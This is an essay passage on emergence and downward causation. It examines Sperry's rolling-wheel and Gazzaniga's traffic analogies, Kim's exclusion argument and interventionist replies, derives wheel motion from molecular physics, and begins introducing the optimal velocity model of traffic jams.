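# Emergent properties and whether they can be predicted from their parts: the wheel and the traffic pattern

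## What were the wheel and traffic analogies meant to show?

An emergent property is a property of a whole that none of its parts has alone. For example, a bicycle can carry a rider across town, but none of its parts can. Philosophers and scientists have argued about such properties for more than a century, and much of the argument is about whether someone who knew everything about the parts could have predicted what the whole would do. The same question now comes up about brains, cities, markets and large AI models. People often cite two images from neuroscience, a wheel rolling downhill and a Los Angeles motorway at rush hour, as evidence that nobody could.

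The wave that football crowds make illustrates the terms of the debate. Its *components*, the parts of the system at the level chosen for description, are the spectators. A physiologist might choose a lower *level* and take muscles or cells as the components. The *arrangement* is who sits where. An *interaction rule* describes how a component's behaviour depends on the components around it, such as "stand up just after your neighbour does, then sit down". If enough people follow the rule, a hump of standing people travels round the ground, although nobody leaves their place. That travelling hump is emergent, but the crowd's weight is not, because each spectator also has weight.

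The wave also *supervenes* on the spectators, which means it cannot differ in any way unless something differs among them. For instance, it cannot speed up if everyone stands and sits at the same moments as before. This relation is modest because it leaves open whether anyone could calculate the wave and whether the wave makes anybody stand.

Emergence is *weak* when the property follows from the components, their arrangement and the interaction rules, even if the derivation is long or surprising. It is *strong* when the property does not follow even from complete knowledge of all three. Surprise is a poor way to tell them apart, because emergent properties may look less emergent, and even expected, to someone who has understood the mechanism, as Rolls (2021) remarks in *A Neuroscience Levels of Explanation Approach to the Mind and the Brain*. A property is *predictable in principle* if a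 reasoner with full information and unlimited computation could derive it, and *predictable in practice* if people can derive it with the information and computation they can get.

### Sperry's wheel

The wheel analogy comes from Roger Sperry, a neurobiologist at the California Institute of Technology, who used it in *Psychological Review* in 1969 and restated it in *Mind-Brain Interaction* (Sperry, 1980). When a wheel rolls downhill, the properties of the whole wheel determine the course and fate of its atoms and molecules, whatever their individual "inclination".

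What he wanted was a model for consciousness. At a conference in 1964 the physiologist John Eccles had put the standard view of the time to him: neuronal circuits can in principle account for everything a person takes in and does, so consciousness seems unnecessary. Sperry thought that this left something out. As the rolling of the wheel settles where its molecules go, he held, so the overall properties of a train of thought settle when and where neurons fire. The components jointly make the whole what it is, and the whole in turn sets their course. (Whether this is true even of a wheel is a separate matter.)

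By 1980 he also needed the wheel to distinguish his view from dualism, the doctrine that mind can exist apart from the brain. Eccles and the philosopher Karl Popper had drawn on his ideas to defend dualism, which he rejected. A rolling wheel suited him because it contains only ordinary matter. He held that mental forces never interrupt or violate the laws of physiology.

Sperry's use of "supervene" can mislead a modern reader. He meant a kind of control from above, as when the programme on a television governs the flow of electrons through the set. Rolls uses the word as most philosophers now do, for a non-causal relation between levels, and holds that causes in the brain are best described as working within a level rather than between levels. Two people can therefore agree that the mind supervenes on the brain but disagree about whether it controls the brain from above, which is what the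 wheel analogy was meant to show.

The claim in the wheel example is about what determines a molecule's path, not about prediction. A critic could reject it while granting that rolling is a property no molecule has, or accept it while thinking that the motion is easy to calculate.

### Gazzaniga's traffic

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga makes the traffic analogy in his book *Who's in Charge?* (2011). Farnam Street's *Who's in Charge of Our Minds?* reproduces the passage. He writes that nobody could look at a cam shaft, the part that opens and closes an engine's valves, and predict that the freeway will be full at 5:15 pm from Monday to Friday, or look at a brake pad and predict that traffic would exist at all. He asks whether the man who invented the wheel ever pictured the 405, the motorway through western Los Angeles, on a Friday evening. He adds that even the individual car is the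 wrong level for analysing traffic.

He adds that if you put cars and drivers together, and include location, time, weather and society, "at that level you can predict traffic". He ends the passage with new laws that the parts "alone" do not predict, and the word "alone" is important to his claim.

Gazzaniga has told the traffic story in several versions, some of them stronger than the book's. In a talk from a 2011 master class held by Edge, a website for scientific conversation, he said that cars "in no way tell us about traffic", and that interacting cars acquire capacities that no study of individual cars could describe. In *Your Brain is Automatic. You Are Free*, a Big Think interview, he said that knowing exactly how cars work does nothing to prepare us for traffic, which is "another level of organization". *Neuroscience and the Law*, the Association for Psychological Science's report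 of a lecture, says that an alternator will never explain traffic patterns in Hong Kong. Someone who read only these shorter versions could think Gazzaniga believes traffic can't be predicted, but the book says it can.

In the book, Gazzaniga uses the passage to explain how a brain made of many specialised modules can give rise to what feels like a single mind. He has long been interested in levels of organisation. *Neuroscience and the correct level of explanation for understanding mind* (Gazzaniga, 2010) describes an extraterrestrial who tours neuroscience laboratories and concludes that humans have not grasped how best to understand the relation of mind to brain. In his talks, however, Gazzaniga usually uses the traffic analogy to make an argument about law. He had spent years on a project in which lawyers, philosophers and neuroscientists asked whether evidence about a defendant's brain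 should reduce the defendant's guilt. In his talk at Edge, he answered that brains are automatic and that responsibility arises between people rather than in their brains. He located it in the rules by which people hold one another to account, and compared this to the way traffic arises between cars.

A speaker in the Edge discussion pointed out that the threat of prison makes people less likely to rob a liquor store, while no threat works on a car. The comparison also supports less than Gazzaniga wants it to. If traffic depends on what drivers do, then facts about drivers matter to traffic. By the same reasoning, facts about brains could matter to who deserves blame, even if responsibility belongs to a higher level. Gazzaniga partly concedes this when he describes research on impulsive teenagers and leaves society to decide whether such findings should count as an excuse.

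Both analogies include a wheel, but in Sperry's the wheel is the whole and its molecules are the parts, while in Gazzaniga's the wheel is one part of a car, which is itself only part of the traffic. Sperry wanted to show how a whole controls its parts. The website Farnam Street, by contrast, introduces Gazzaniga's passage by saying that the brain is more like traffic than like a car because nobody is in control. That interpretation is the website's own, and Gazzaniga might not accept it without qualification, because the abstract of his sixth Gifford Lecture, in University of Edinburgh's *We are the Law*, calls the mind and brain together a "downwardly causal system", which is much closer to the view of Sperry, his teacher.

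### Four meanings of "not predictable from the parts"

What the phrase means depends on how much the person making the prediction knows. There are at least four possibilities.

| What the predictor knows | In the traffic case | What the two authors hold |
|---|---|---|
| One part | A cam shaft, or a single car in perfect detail | Gazzaniga: no prediction |
| All the parts, as a list | Every car and driver in Los Angeles, without their positions or their reactions to each other | Gazzaniga: no prediction from the parts "alone". Sperry: taking a whole to pieces loses the whole |
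| Parts, arrangement and interaction rules | The same cars on a mapped road, with each driver's way of reacting to the car in front | Neither clearly denies that prediction is possible |
| All of this and the surroundings | Working hours, weather, where people live and where their jobs are | Gazzaniga: prediction possible. Sperry: possible in principle, seldom in practice |

A property can be impossible to predict from one part without being emergent. Nobody can work out the weight of a crowd from one spectator without knowing how many others there are, and weight is not emergent. So the cam shaft and the alternator prove very little. The brake pad is a slightly better example because it affects how fast a car can slow down, but it has nothing to do with when the driver decides to slow. Leaving out the driver also weakens Gazzaniga's stronger claim that full knowledge of cars would not prepare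 us for traffic. A car reacts to the car in front only because a person or software is driving it. Traffic arises from cars and drivers together, so someone who has studied only cars has studied only part of what produces it.

A full list of parts is a more serious test, because prediction still fails when no part is missing. Sperry explains his use of "irreducible" with a building. An earthquake can reduce a building to rubble in the everyday sense. In Sperry's sense the building is irreducible, because even someone who takes it apart with great care ends up without a building. Sperry says the relations of the pieces in space and time have been lost. This is true, but on this point his irreducibility amounts to the observation that arrangement matters. That is a weaker objection to reductionism than it sounds, because someone who wants to derive the whole from its parts can record where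 each piece was before dismantling anything, and can count that record among the things known.

A predictor who also knows the arrangement and the interaction rules may be able to show that traffic on a crowded road will jam. They could not show that it will jam at 5:15, because the rules for how drivers react to one another don't include when the working day ends. This gap is not evidence of strong emergence, because employers' timetables and the map of the city would fill it. A defender of strong emergence would have to show that something remains underivable even when the surroundings are included, and Gazzaniga's own sentence about predicting traffic suggests the opposite.

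Sperry's classroom analogy of a television has the same structure. Someone with a complete knowledge of electronics could build and repair the set but still couldn't use that knowledge to explain why Mary struck John on channel 4. But that knowledge is general theory about the set, and the quarrel comes from the signal that the aerial receives. Sperry conceded that the analogy fails here, because one can trace television programmes back to a recording studio, whereas a brain largely programs itself.

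The inventor of the wheel hardly belongs in the table. Gazzaniga asks what one man pictured thousands of years before engines, tarmac or office hours. The inventor didn't foresee traffic on the 405 because he had so little information. We can't infer from his failure what a reasoner with all the facts could derive, which is the question that separates weak from strong emergence.

### Sperry on what is predictable in principle

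In the same article, Sperry rejected the claim that emergent properties are unpredictable, although people often use the wheel to support it. He was responding to Popper, who believed that emergence leaves the world open and undetermined. Sperry answered that whenever the same elements come together in the same way under the same conditions, the same new properties emerge. He concluded that emergence is causal and deterministic, and "to this extent and in this sense" predictable in principle, but rarely in practice. He set quantum indeterminacy aside as irrelevant to the question.

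That sentence rules out the popular reading of the wheel as a whole that defies prediction. It does not quite make Sperry a believer in weak emergence, because he argues from repeatability. A baker who has made the same loaf a thousand times can predict the next one without knowing any chemistry, and repeatability guarantees this kind of prediction. Weak emergence also requires that a chemist who had never seen bread could work out from flour, water, yeast and heat that the dough would rise. Sperry's argument against Popper does not show that this second kind of prediction is possible.

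Other passages suggest that Sperry may have doubted that the laws at one level can be derived from those of the level below. He writes that mental events follow laws of their own, which nobody can reduce to those of neurophysiology, and he quotes a 1964 lecture in which he had said that evolution keeps adding new laws for future scientists to "discover and formulate". If scientists have to discover the laws at each level, they are not deriving them from the level below. But he does not say that a derivation is impossible, and he may mean "irreducible" in the same sense as he did for the building. The text firmly supports determinism but is ambiguous about derivability, so it is better not to cite Sperry for either side of that question.

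### Newsome on organisation

William Newsome, a Stanford neurobiologist, wrote *Neuroscience, Explanation, and the Problem of Free Will* as a commentary on a chapter in which Gazzaniga sets out his views on free will. Newsome agrees that organised systems have causal powers that their unorganised parts lack, and considers the point barely controversial. For example, a lion can kill him but a pile of lion parts cannot, and a computer can break a complex signal into its component frequencies but a bucket of transistors cannot.

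He adds an account of where the new power comes from. Components typically keep the same physics when somebody, or evolution, organises them into a mechanism. A transistor in a computer obeys the same rules it obeyed in the bucket, but the computer's organisation uses that physics to get something done. Physics therefore limits what the machine can do without determining what it does, because the same chips could have gone into many different circuits. This is a convincing argument that a list of parts is not enough to tell us what a machine does. It doesn't support strong emergence, because a circuit diagram, together with the physics of the transistors, supplies the missing information about how the parts are organised.

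Newsome's further argument concerns understanding more than prediction. He imagines himself in a library, with enough intelligence and computing power to write the quantum-mechanical wave equation for every atom in the building over the next twenty minutes. The equation would give the best probabilistic forecast that fundamental physics allows. But it would contain no terms for books, desks, students or ideas, and someone who replaced their ordinary understanding of a library with it would know nothing about any of them. Someone who had seen his calendar, however, could say with some confidence that he would leave in fifteen minutes because he had promised his wife.

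The example shows convincingly that atoms are the wrong place to start for predicting when Newsome will go home. It is less clear that books and promises couldn't be identified from the atoms. A reasoner with unlimited computation could presumably search the predicted motions for things that hold together and get carried about, and arrive at something like a book. Finding a promise would be much harder. Newsome's argument doesn't require the task to be impossible, since he is defending the higher-level description as real and useful. He grants that one could in principle also change his departure time by adjusting the fifty million or so neurons that he guesses embody his belief about when to leave, but telling him that his wife wants him home sooner would change it in one step.

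Newsome disagrees with Gazzaniga about what to conclude from this. Gazzaniga treats the brain as a determined system, regards the feeling of being in charge as largely an illusion, and looks for responsibility in society. Newsome puts more weight on chance in how the brain works. He also thinks the brain itself has a higher level that matters, because beliefs and intentions are organised states of the brain and cause what people do. In terms of the analogy, Newsome thinks a working car is already more than a matter of its parts, whereas Gazzaniga turns to traffic for an example.

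## Can a wheel's rolling be derived from its molecules, and does the wheel move them?

Anyone who has watched a few wheels roll downhill can predict what the next one will do. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, in *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999), calls this inductive prediction and distinguishes it from theoretical prediction, which is worked out from the parts and their relations. The rolling of Sperry's wheel can also be predicted theoretically, and the derivation takes about half a page.

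### From molecules to rolling

A steel wheel weighing one kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atoms. (Sperry spoke of atoms and molecules; this section calls both "molecules".) Describing their positions takes three numbers for each one, but the bonds between them make the task manageable. Neighbouring molecules in a solid attract each other when pulled slightly apart and repel each other when squeezed together, so each pair stays at a nearly constant distance. The forces on a wheel rolling down a gentle hill are far too weak to change those distances noticeably.

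If the distances between the molecules stay the same, the molecules can only move together, as a rigid body. Six numbers then determine where all of them are: three for the position of the wheel's centre and three for its orientation. If the wheel also stays upright, goes straight and doesn't slip, one number, the distance it has travelled, is enough.

The next step is to find the acceleration. Newton's second law applies to each molecule separately: its mass times its acceleration equals the total force on it. That force comes from gravity, from its neighbours and, for the few molecules touching the ground, from the slope. Now add up the equations for all the molecules. The forces between neighbours disappear from the total, because whenever one molecule pulls another, the other pulls back equally hard. What remains describes the motion of the wheel's centre. With m for the wheel's mass,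 a for its acceleration down the slope, g for the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and f for the friction where the wheel meets the ground,

m a = m g sin(angle) − f

A second sum deals with the turning. A force turns a wheel more effectively the further from the axle it acts, so this time each force counts in proportion to that distance. The forces between neighbours cancel again. Gravity has no turning effect about the centre, because its pull on one side balances its pull on the other. That leaves friction, acting at the wheel's radius R, and working against it is the wheel's resistance to changes in its spin, its *moment of inertia*, I. To find I, multiply each molecule's mass by the square of its distance from the axle, then add up the results. If α is the rate at which the spin speeds up,

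f R = I α

A wheel that rolls without slipping moves forward by one circumference for each full turn, which means that a = Rα. Substituting this into the second equation gives f = I a/R², and putting that into the first gives

a = g sin(angle) / (1 + I/mR²)

In a thin hoop every molecule lies at distance R from the axle, so I is simply mR². In a solid disc the molecules lie at every distance from zero to R, and the average of the squared distances is half of R², so I is half as large. On a slope of ten degrees the formula gives these results:

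| Object | I/mR² | Acceleration | Time to cover 10 m from rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 1 | 0.85 m/s² | 4.8 s |
| Solid disc | ½ | 1.14 m/s² | 4.2 s |
| Block sliding without friction | none, as it does not turn | 1.70 m/s² | 3.4 s |

Even if the hoop and the disc have the same mass, the same radius and the same number of identical molecules, the disc reaches the bottom more than half a second sooner. The difference comes entirely from where the molecules are. Predicting it requires knowing how the molecules are arranged as well as which ones there are, but it doesn't require ever having seen a wheel. The calculation also gives results that many people would not guess. For example, mass and radius cancel out, so a heavy hoop and a light one, or a large one and a small one, stay level all the way down.

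It also predicts when the wheel will fail to roll. To roll, the hoop needs friction of about 0.09 times the force with which it presses on the slope, and the disc needs about 0.06 times. Both will roll easily on a dry road, but they may slide on wet ice.

The path of each molecule can be derived as well. A molecule on the rim is momentarily at rest when it touches the ground, and half a turn later, at the top, it is moving twice as fast as the axle. It traces an arch between one contact with the ground and the next. This path is the "course" that Sperry said the wheel imposes on its molecules.

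The terms "rigid body" and "moment of inertia" describe the whole wheel, but using them in the derivation isn't cheating, because both are shorthand for facts about molecules. A large enough computer could find the same motion without either term by following every molecule, using only gravity, the ground and the pushes of neighbouring molecules. A better objection is that the calculation takes the bonds for granted. Bonds come from the behaviour of electrons and nuclei, so a physicist who chose those as the components would have to derive the bonds first. That is much harder, but the difficulty has nothing to do with rolling.

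### Mass, moment of inertia and Wimsatt's test

Early emergentists such as the biologist C. Lloyd Morgan, writing in 1923, divided the properties of wholes into "resultant" ones, which are additive and predictable, and "emergent" ones, which are new and unpredictable. But a wheel's moment of inertia depends on how its parts are arranged and is still predictable, so this division conflates additivity with predictability.

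The philosopher William Wimsatt called a property of a whole *aggregative* if it is just the sum of the parts' contributions, and he gave four conditions for this. The property must stay the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for similar ones. It must change only in amount when the whole gains or loses parts. It must also stay the same when someone takes the whole apart and reassembles it differently. Finally, the parts must not interact in ways that strengthen or weaken the property.

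Mass passes. A ten-gram weight adds ten grams to a wheel wherever someone attaches it, and melting a hoop down to recast it as a disc leaves the mass as it was. (Strictly, even mass is not quite a plain sum, since atoms weigh very slightly less when they bond. For iron the difference is less than one part in ten billion.)

Moment of inertia fails the conditions about rearranging and reassembling the parts. The same ten-gram weight adds almost nothing to it near the axle, but about 2 per cent on the rim of a one-kilogram disc. Recasting the hoop as a disc of the same radius halves its moment of inertia. The property does pass the condition about helping and hindering, because once the positions are settled, each molecule contributes its mass times its squared distance from the axle, regardless of the others.

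Wimsatt counts a property that fails the test as emergent, and he saw no conflict between emergence in this sense and explaining a whole by its parts. That seems right, but this definition makes emergence very common. Newsome's lion, which can kill when a pile of lion parts can't, is easily emergent, and so is almost any working machine. We therefore can't tell whether anyone could predict a property by showing that it depends on organisation. Kim mentions Wimsatt's conditions with approval but sets them aside, because he takes predictability to be the main idea behind emergence and thinks the difficulty of the calculation is irrelevant.

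### Can a whole act on its own parts?

So far the question has been what people can derive, but Sperry also made a claim about causes. He said that the wheel as a whole determines where its molecules go, whether or not they "happen to like it". Philosophers call this *downward causation*, the influence of a whole on things at a lower level, especially its own parts.

Kim begins by defending the general idea of downward causation, in which large things move small ones. If he drops a one-kilogram vase from his second-floor office, it scatters air molecules on the way down and breaks up on the pavement. No part of the vase weighs a kilogram, so the vase has a power that none of its parts has, and through that power it moves very small things. This kind of downward causation is harmless and shouldn't seem strange.

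Sperry's wheel is different because it supposedly moves its own molecules, and those molecules also make it a rolling wheel. Kim asks whether both can be true, and his answer depends on timing.

Suppose that the wheel's rolling at exactly noon makes one rim molecule move as it does at exactly noon. Kim relies here on a principle he finds plausible, that a thing can use a power only if it already has the property that gives it the power. So the wheel must already be rolling for its rolling to affect the molecule. But it is already rolling only if its molecules, including this one, are already moving in the right way, which leaves nothing for the rolling to bring about. If the molecule is not yet moving in the right way, the wheel isn't yet rolling and can't make it do so. So the whole can't be responsible for what the part is doing at that very moment. Kim allows that someone could reject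 the principle and accept a circle of causes, though he doesn't recommend it.

The difficulty disappears if the effect comes later. The wheel's rolling at noon can cause a molecule to be at the top of the wheel half a second later, because the molecule's later position is not part of what made the wheel roll at noon. Kim gives many similar examples. When he walks to the kitchen, his organs go with him, and when one of Sperry's birds flies off, its cells go too. He finds such cases coherent but unremarkable, since we expect a thing's state now to affect its state a moment later.

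He adds that a classic emergentist like Morgan would probably not have accepted the wheel as an example. The wheel's motion is just the motion of its molecules taken together, whereas emergentists were looking for a new kind of property with an influence of its own. The forces in the calculation support this. A rim molecule follows its arch because gravity pulls on it and its neighbours pull it towards the axle. The wheel as a whole adds no further force. The molecule's bonds to its neighbours explain why it moves differently than it would if left to itself on the hillside, a difference that probably makes Sperry's description appealing.

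The wheel also differs from what Sperry wanted it to illustrate. Rolling moves the molecules through space but leaves them in the same positions relative to one another, whereas a thought that controlled a brain would have to change how its neurons affect one another.

### Kim's exclusion argument

A wheel's properties can influence later events, but Kim thinks that the properties emergentists care most about cannot. His argument starts from an example in which a pain makes someone want an aspirin, and both the pain and the wish emerge from states of the brain.

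1. The wish depends on a brain state. Once that brain state occurs, the wish occurs too, whatever happened earlier. So the pain can produce the wish only by producing the brain state beneath it. Kim compares a sculptor, who can make a block of marble beautiful only by changing its shape and surface.
2. The pain also depends on a brain state, an earlier one, which is enough to guarantee the pain.
3. Suppose that the pain, by some law of nature, is enough to bring about the later brain state. Then the earlier brain state is enough as well, since it guarantees the pain. It therefore qualifies as a cause of the later brain state.
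4. The earlier brain state, the pain and the later brain state are not like three dominoes in a row. The pain doesn't come after the brain state that it emerges from, and emerging from something is not the same as being caused by it.
5. So the earlier brain state can account for the later one by itself, and the pain has nothing left to do.

This is called the *exclusion argument* because the lower-level cause seems to exclude the higher-level one. Kim offers one way out. If the pain could be reduced to its brain state, it would have all of that state's causal power. But then it would not be a separate, higher-level property, and emergentists define emergent properties as ones that can't be reduced, so they must choose between a pain that causes nothing and a pain that isn't emergent in their sense. Kim wrote in 1999 that no reply had yet succeeded.

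A wheel's rolling reduces to the organised motion of its molecules, so it keeps its causal power, and a rolling wheel can knock over a fence. But Sperry can't claim that the wheel adds some influence of its own to that of its molecules in their arrangement. Kim says in a note that complex systems obviously bring new causal powers into the world, so he isn't claiming that organisation is powerless. He also lets readers who find the details too complicated restrict his argument to consciousness and other standard examples of emergence.

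The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Downward Causation*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way physicists write equations, though he warns that the subject is well outside his field. A description in terms of atoms and forces is complete in the sense that it has as many equations as unknowns. Adding another equation for the influence of the whole would give more equations than unknowns, and such a system generally has no solution. Newton's law for each molecule, together with gravity and the ground, already determines the wheel's motion, so the wheel as a whole adds no further influence.

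Carroll holds that a gas is as truly a fluid with a pressure as it is a collection of molecules, and he does not conclude that wheels or choices are illusions. He thinks trouble starts only when people mix the two vocabularies and ask questions such as what their feelings do to their protons. Readers objected that everyone mixes levels all the time. One gave the example "I turned the car key", and another pointed out that a severed nerve can explain why someone's hand stayed still after they had chosen to move it. Carroll answered that if a description keeps relying on something outside it, one should add terms to it until it no longer does. This advice is reasonable for a physicist building a model but much less helpful to a doctor, since much of medicine consists of tracing how changes in cells affect what a patient can do.

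### Sperry's reply about spacing and timing

Sperry died in 1994 and never saw Kim's paper, but he had already answered the general charge that the parts do all the causing. In *The Impact and Promise of the Cognitive Revolution*, from 1993, he argued that the spacing and timing of a system's components is "in itself causative". A cathedral and a sewage outlet contain the same kinds of subatomic particles, and the pattern makes one of them a cathedral. He thought that neither Newton's physics nor quantum mechanics took proper account of patterns. He had made the same point in 1980, writing that the laws governing material components leave out their spacing and timing.

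The first half of this is correct, as the race between the hoop and the disc shows. Both have the same particles, and the pattern alone determines which one wins. But physics includes the pattern. The formula for I contains the square of each molecule's distance from the axle, and the forces between neighbours depend on how far apart they are. Newton's laws don't specify where the molecules of a particular wheel are, and if that is all Sperry meant, he was right. But physicists can measure the positions and put them into the laws, just as someone could record where each piece of his building was before dismantling it.

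The reply has another problem. Sperry was proud that his theory left science's existing account of the lower levels unchanged. He said earlier defenders of the mind had tried to insert consciousness into the chains of cause and effect between brain cells, whereas he kept those chains intact and placed them inside a larger system. But if each state of the cells leads to the next, Kim's third step applies and the larger system has nothing to add. It could add something only if the chains had gaps, which would contradict Sperry's claim that they are intact. Sperry wanted to say that the lower-level account is correct but incomplete, yet he never identified anything a single neuron does that its own state, its neighbours and its inputs fail to explain. Without such an example, the pattern is best seen as part of the lower-level account.

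### Causes within levels, constitution between them

However, people often say that wholes affect their parts, and not only in philosophy. Doctors, for example, say that exercise changes how muscle cells use sugar. *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) tries to explain what is true in such statements without treating wholes as causes that act on their parts.

Their levels are levels of a mechanism, where one thing is at a lower level than another if it is a working component of it. A rod cell is at a lower level than the eye it belongs to, because it helps the eye turn light into nerve signals. But a virus that kills a general is not at a lower level than she is, however small it is, because it was never one of her parts. On this definition, causes operate only within a level, and the relation between levels is *constitution*, meaning that the activity of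 the parts, suitably organised, is the activity of the whole.

Craver and Bechtel give several reasons for distinguishing causation from the relation between a whole and its parts. We normally expect a cause and its effect to be separate things, but a whole is not separate from its parts. Saying a whole sentence, for example, doesn't cause you to say its first half. Causes also work in one direction, as when a virus produces spots but the spots don't produce the virus, whereas a change in the parts is always a change in the whole, and vice versa. On some theories, a cause passes something, such as energy, to its effect, but a wheel can't pass its molecules energy that they already have. Craver and Bechtel borrow an example from the philosopher Patricia Churchland to show how easily people confuse the two relations. A Betty Crocker cookbook correctly says that a microwave oven makes the molecules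 in food move faster, but then says that these molecules heat the food by rubbing together. The second claim is mistaken because the molecules' faster motion is itself the heat.

In their simplest example, Ignatius pushes a cart full of hotdogs to a street corner. The hotdogs arrive because they were in the cart, "carried along for the ride", and there is no need to add that the cart's movement caused theirs. The same goes for the molecules of Sperry's wheel. Gravity and the slope set the wheel in motion, and the wheel's motion consists of the motion of its molecules, so their motion needs no further explanation.

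Another example is closer to what Sperry wanted, because the parts start working differently instead of just moving with the whole. When Hal starts a game of tennis, his muscle cells soon take up more glucose. Craver and Bechtel explain this entirely by ordinary causes between events in his body, rather than by the game acting on his cells. Nerve signals reaching Hal's muscles are part of his playing tennis. The signals make the muscle cells contract, which uses up ATP, the molecule that supplies them with energy, and leaves ADP behind. More ADP allows the reactions that break down glucose to run faster. The only link between levels is that some of these events are part of playing tennis.

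This also explains why experiments can seem to show causes running in both directions. Damaging a brain region may impair memory, which looks like a part acting on a whole. Giving someone a memory task may increase blood flow to the same region, which looks like the whole acting on the part. If the region's activity is part of remembering, we should expect both results.

Craver and Bechtel admit that none of their arguments is decisive, since someone could always stretch the word "cause" to cover the relation between wholes and parts. This broader meaning would have to be very useful to justify the confusion, and their examples suggest that we can do without it. But they assume without argument that higher-level causes exist, and they don't claim that a mechanism has causal powers beyond those of its organised parts. They explain how Hal's tennis relates to his cells, but they don't answer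 Kim's question of why we should call the tennis a cause of anything if the cells can account for it all.

### The interventionist defence

The best-known answer uses the *interventionist* theory of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward has done much to develop. According to this theory, A causes B if changing A would change B, provided that whatever changes A can affect B only through A. A storm usually follows when a barometer falls, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the barometer doesn't cause the storm. The theory fits how scientists run experiments, and it treats causes as things we could use to control an outcome.

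Seen this way, Kim's third step looks weaker. It says that an earlier brain state causes a later one if it is enough to guarantee it. But a condition can guarantee a result and still include many details that make no difference to it. For example, the exact position of every molecule on the slope was enough to guarantee that a particular disc would take 4.2 seconds to cover ten metres. Swapping any two iron atoms in the rim, or turning the disc a few degrees before releasing it, would not have changed that time, but shifting mass from the middle to the rim would have. The time therefore depends on how the mass is distributed, which is a property of the whole disc. An engineer who wanted a faster wheel would need to know that distribution and could ignore the other details.

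Abbott's *Abstractions and implementations* recounts a similar point by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about a square peg that won't go into a round hole. A quantum-mechanical explanation would apply to one peg and one hole in one position, while the geometric explanation applies to every peg and hole of those shapes, whatever their material. Some researchers have tried to quantify how much a higher-level description gains in this way. Putnam's point also helps to explain why a few words could change Newsome's departure time more easily than an adjustment to his neurons.

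Critics reply that to test whether a pain causes the wish for an aspirin, we would have to change the pain without changing anything else that might lead to the wish. But nobody can change a pain and leave its brain state alone, because the pain supervenes on it. They conclude that no proper test is possible and that the theory doesn't solve Kim's problem. Defenders of the theory answer that it makes sense to hold something fixed only if it could have stayed the same while the pain changed. A cook who wants to know whether a hotter oven browns bread faster doesn't try to raise the temperature while keeping the air molecules at their old speeds. The defenders seem to be right, because the critics' rule would imply that temperature can't cause anything.

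The interventionist defence still supports less than Sperry claimed. It supports the claim that properties of wholes cause later events, including later events among their own parts. It doesn't support the idea that a whole acts on its parts at the same instant, because changing how the wheel is rolling at noon already means changing how its molecules are moving at noon. Nor does it show that the wheel's properties are anything beyond the molecules and their arrangement. The moment of inertia affects the race, but it is still a sum over molecules. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a cause is. Kim looks for whatever is enough to produce the effect, while interventionists look for what we would have to change to get a different one. Abbott, a computer scientist, calls downward causation a "zombie idea" and prefers to speak of "downward entailment". That term suits the wheel quite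 well, since the fact that the wheel has made half a turn implies that a molecule from the bottom of the rim is now at the top, but doesn't add another force on the molecule.

### Does traffic constrain cars?

The publisher's description of Gazzaniga's *Who's in Charge?* uses a milder word, saying that the mind "constrains" the brain just as traffic constrains the cars that create it. For example, a car that can go 200 km/h might go only 10 km/h in a traffic jam, even though nothing is wrong with its engine.

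The car in front holds it back. The jam partly consists of this car crawling along, so for the reason Kim gave, the jam can't make it crawl at that same moment, but the cars that braked further ahead a few seconds earlier can. "Traffic constrains cars" is then a convenient way of saying that each driver's options depend on what nearby drivers have just done. In Craver and Bechtel's terms, drivers are more like Hal's muscle cells than like hotdogs in a cart, because they respond to their situation.

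Unlike a wheel's molecules, drivers can learn about the whole pattern and respond to it. A driver at home can hear on the radio that the motorway is jammed and decide to leave an hour later. This fact about the whole affects what she does, and it would have had the same effect if different cars had made up the jam. An interventionist would call the jam a cause of her decision. But she was not part of the jam when she heard about it, and the news reached her through cameras and a transmitter, so its effect on her is no more mysterious than Kim's vase hitting the pavement.

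In *Determined* (2023), the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky objects to claims like Gazzaniga's. He argues that an emergent state does not alter how its parts work, so each neuron still behaves like a neuron, however remarkable the thing they produce together. Some writers on free will hope that a mind emerging from the brain could escape the causes that govern brain cells, but Sapolsky thinks it could not. In his review of *Determined*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer complains that the book argues at length that our behaviour has such causes without showing that this would rule out free will.

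Sapolsky is right about the parts if "how its parts work" refers to the laws they obey. A molecule in a wheel follows the same physics as a molecule in a heap of filings. Newsome said the same of transistors, and Sperry insisted that mental forces never violate the laws of physiology. But what a part does under those laws depends heavily on its surroundings, and "constrains" needs to mean only that. Gazzaniga and Sapolsky can both be right, as long as Gazzaniga doesn't use the constraint to suggest that the brain's own causes determine its behavior any less.

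The objection needs one qualification, because in some systems the parts themselves change. Craver and Bechtel use the example of the hero of *Citizen Kane*, who as a boy loses his mother and his sled on the same day and remembers the sled as he dies. If current theories of memory are correct, the experience changed the strength of the connections between cells in his brain. Those cells still obeyed the laws of chemistry, but they responded to one another differently. The steel molecules in a rolling wheel don't change in this way, which is one reason the wheel was so easy to calculate. But a driver who has once run into the back of another car may leave a longer gap for years, and a prediction based on her old habits would be wrong.

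## Can a traffic jam be derived from how drivers react to each other?

Many motorway jams have an obvious cause, such as a crash, roadworks or a crowded slip road, but others seem to have none. Drivers brake, crawl for a few minutes and speed up again without passing anything that could have held them up. These *phantom jams* are a harder test than the wheel, because no bonds hold cars at fixed distances and the jam moves in the opposite direction to the cars in it. To derive one, we have to start from how a driver reacts to the car in front and arrive at a jam without assuming one.

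### The optimal velocity model

In the 1990s a group of Japanese physicists proposed a rule simple enough to make the attempt. Bando, Hasebe and colleagues (1994), in *Structure Stability of Congestion in Traffic Dynamics*, imagined cars following one another round a single-lane loop, with no overtaking. Each driver looks only at the gap h to the car ahead, and for every gap there is a speed V(h) at which she wants to travel. V(h) is low when the gap is short, rises as the gap widens and levels off at the speed she would choose on an empty road. She can't jump straight to that speed. She can only press a pedal, so the rule gives her acceleration:

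acceleration = a × (V(h) − present speed)

The number a, her *sensitivity*, describes how quickly she corrects her speed. If the gap stayed the same, a driver with a sensitivity of 0.5 per second would close about 63 per cent of the difference between her current speed and V(h) in two seconds. Traffic researchers call this description of driving the *optimal velocity model*. It treats all drivers as identical and leaves out hills, lanes, the length of the cars and anything a driver might see beyond the car in front.

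The lag matters more than these omissions. In most earlier models, speed depended directly on the gap, and Bando and colleagues point out that such models never become unstable unless the modeller adds a delay in the driver's response. Their own model already includes a lag, because a car needs time to change speed.

### When even flow breaks down

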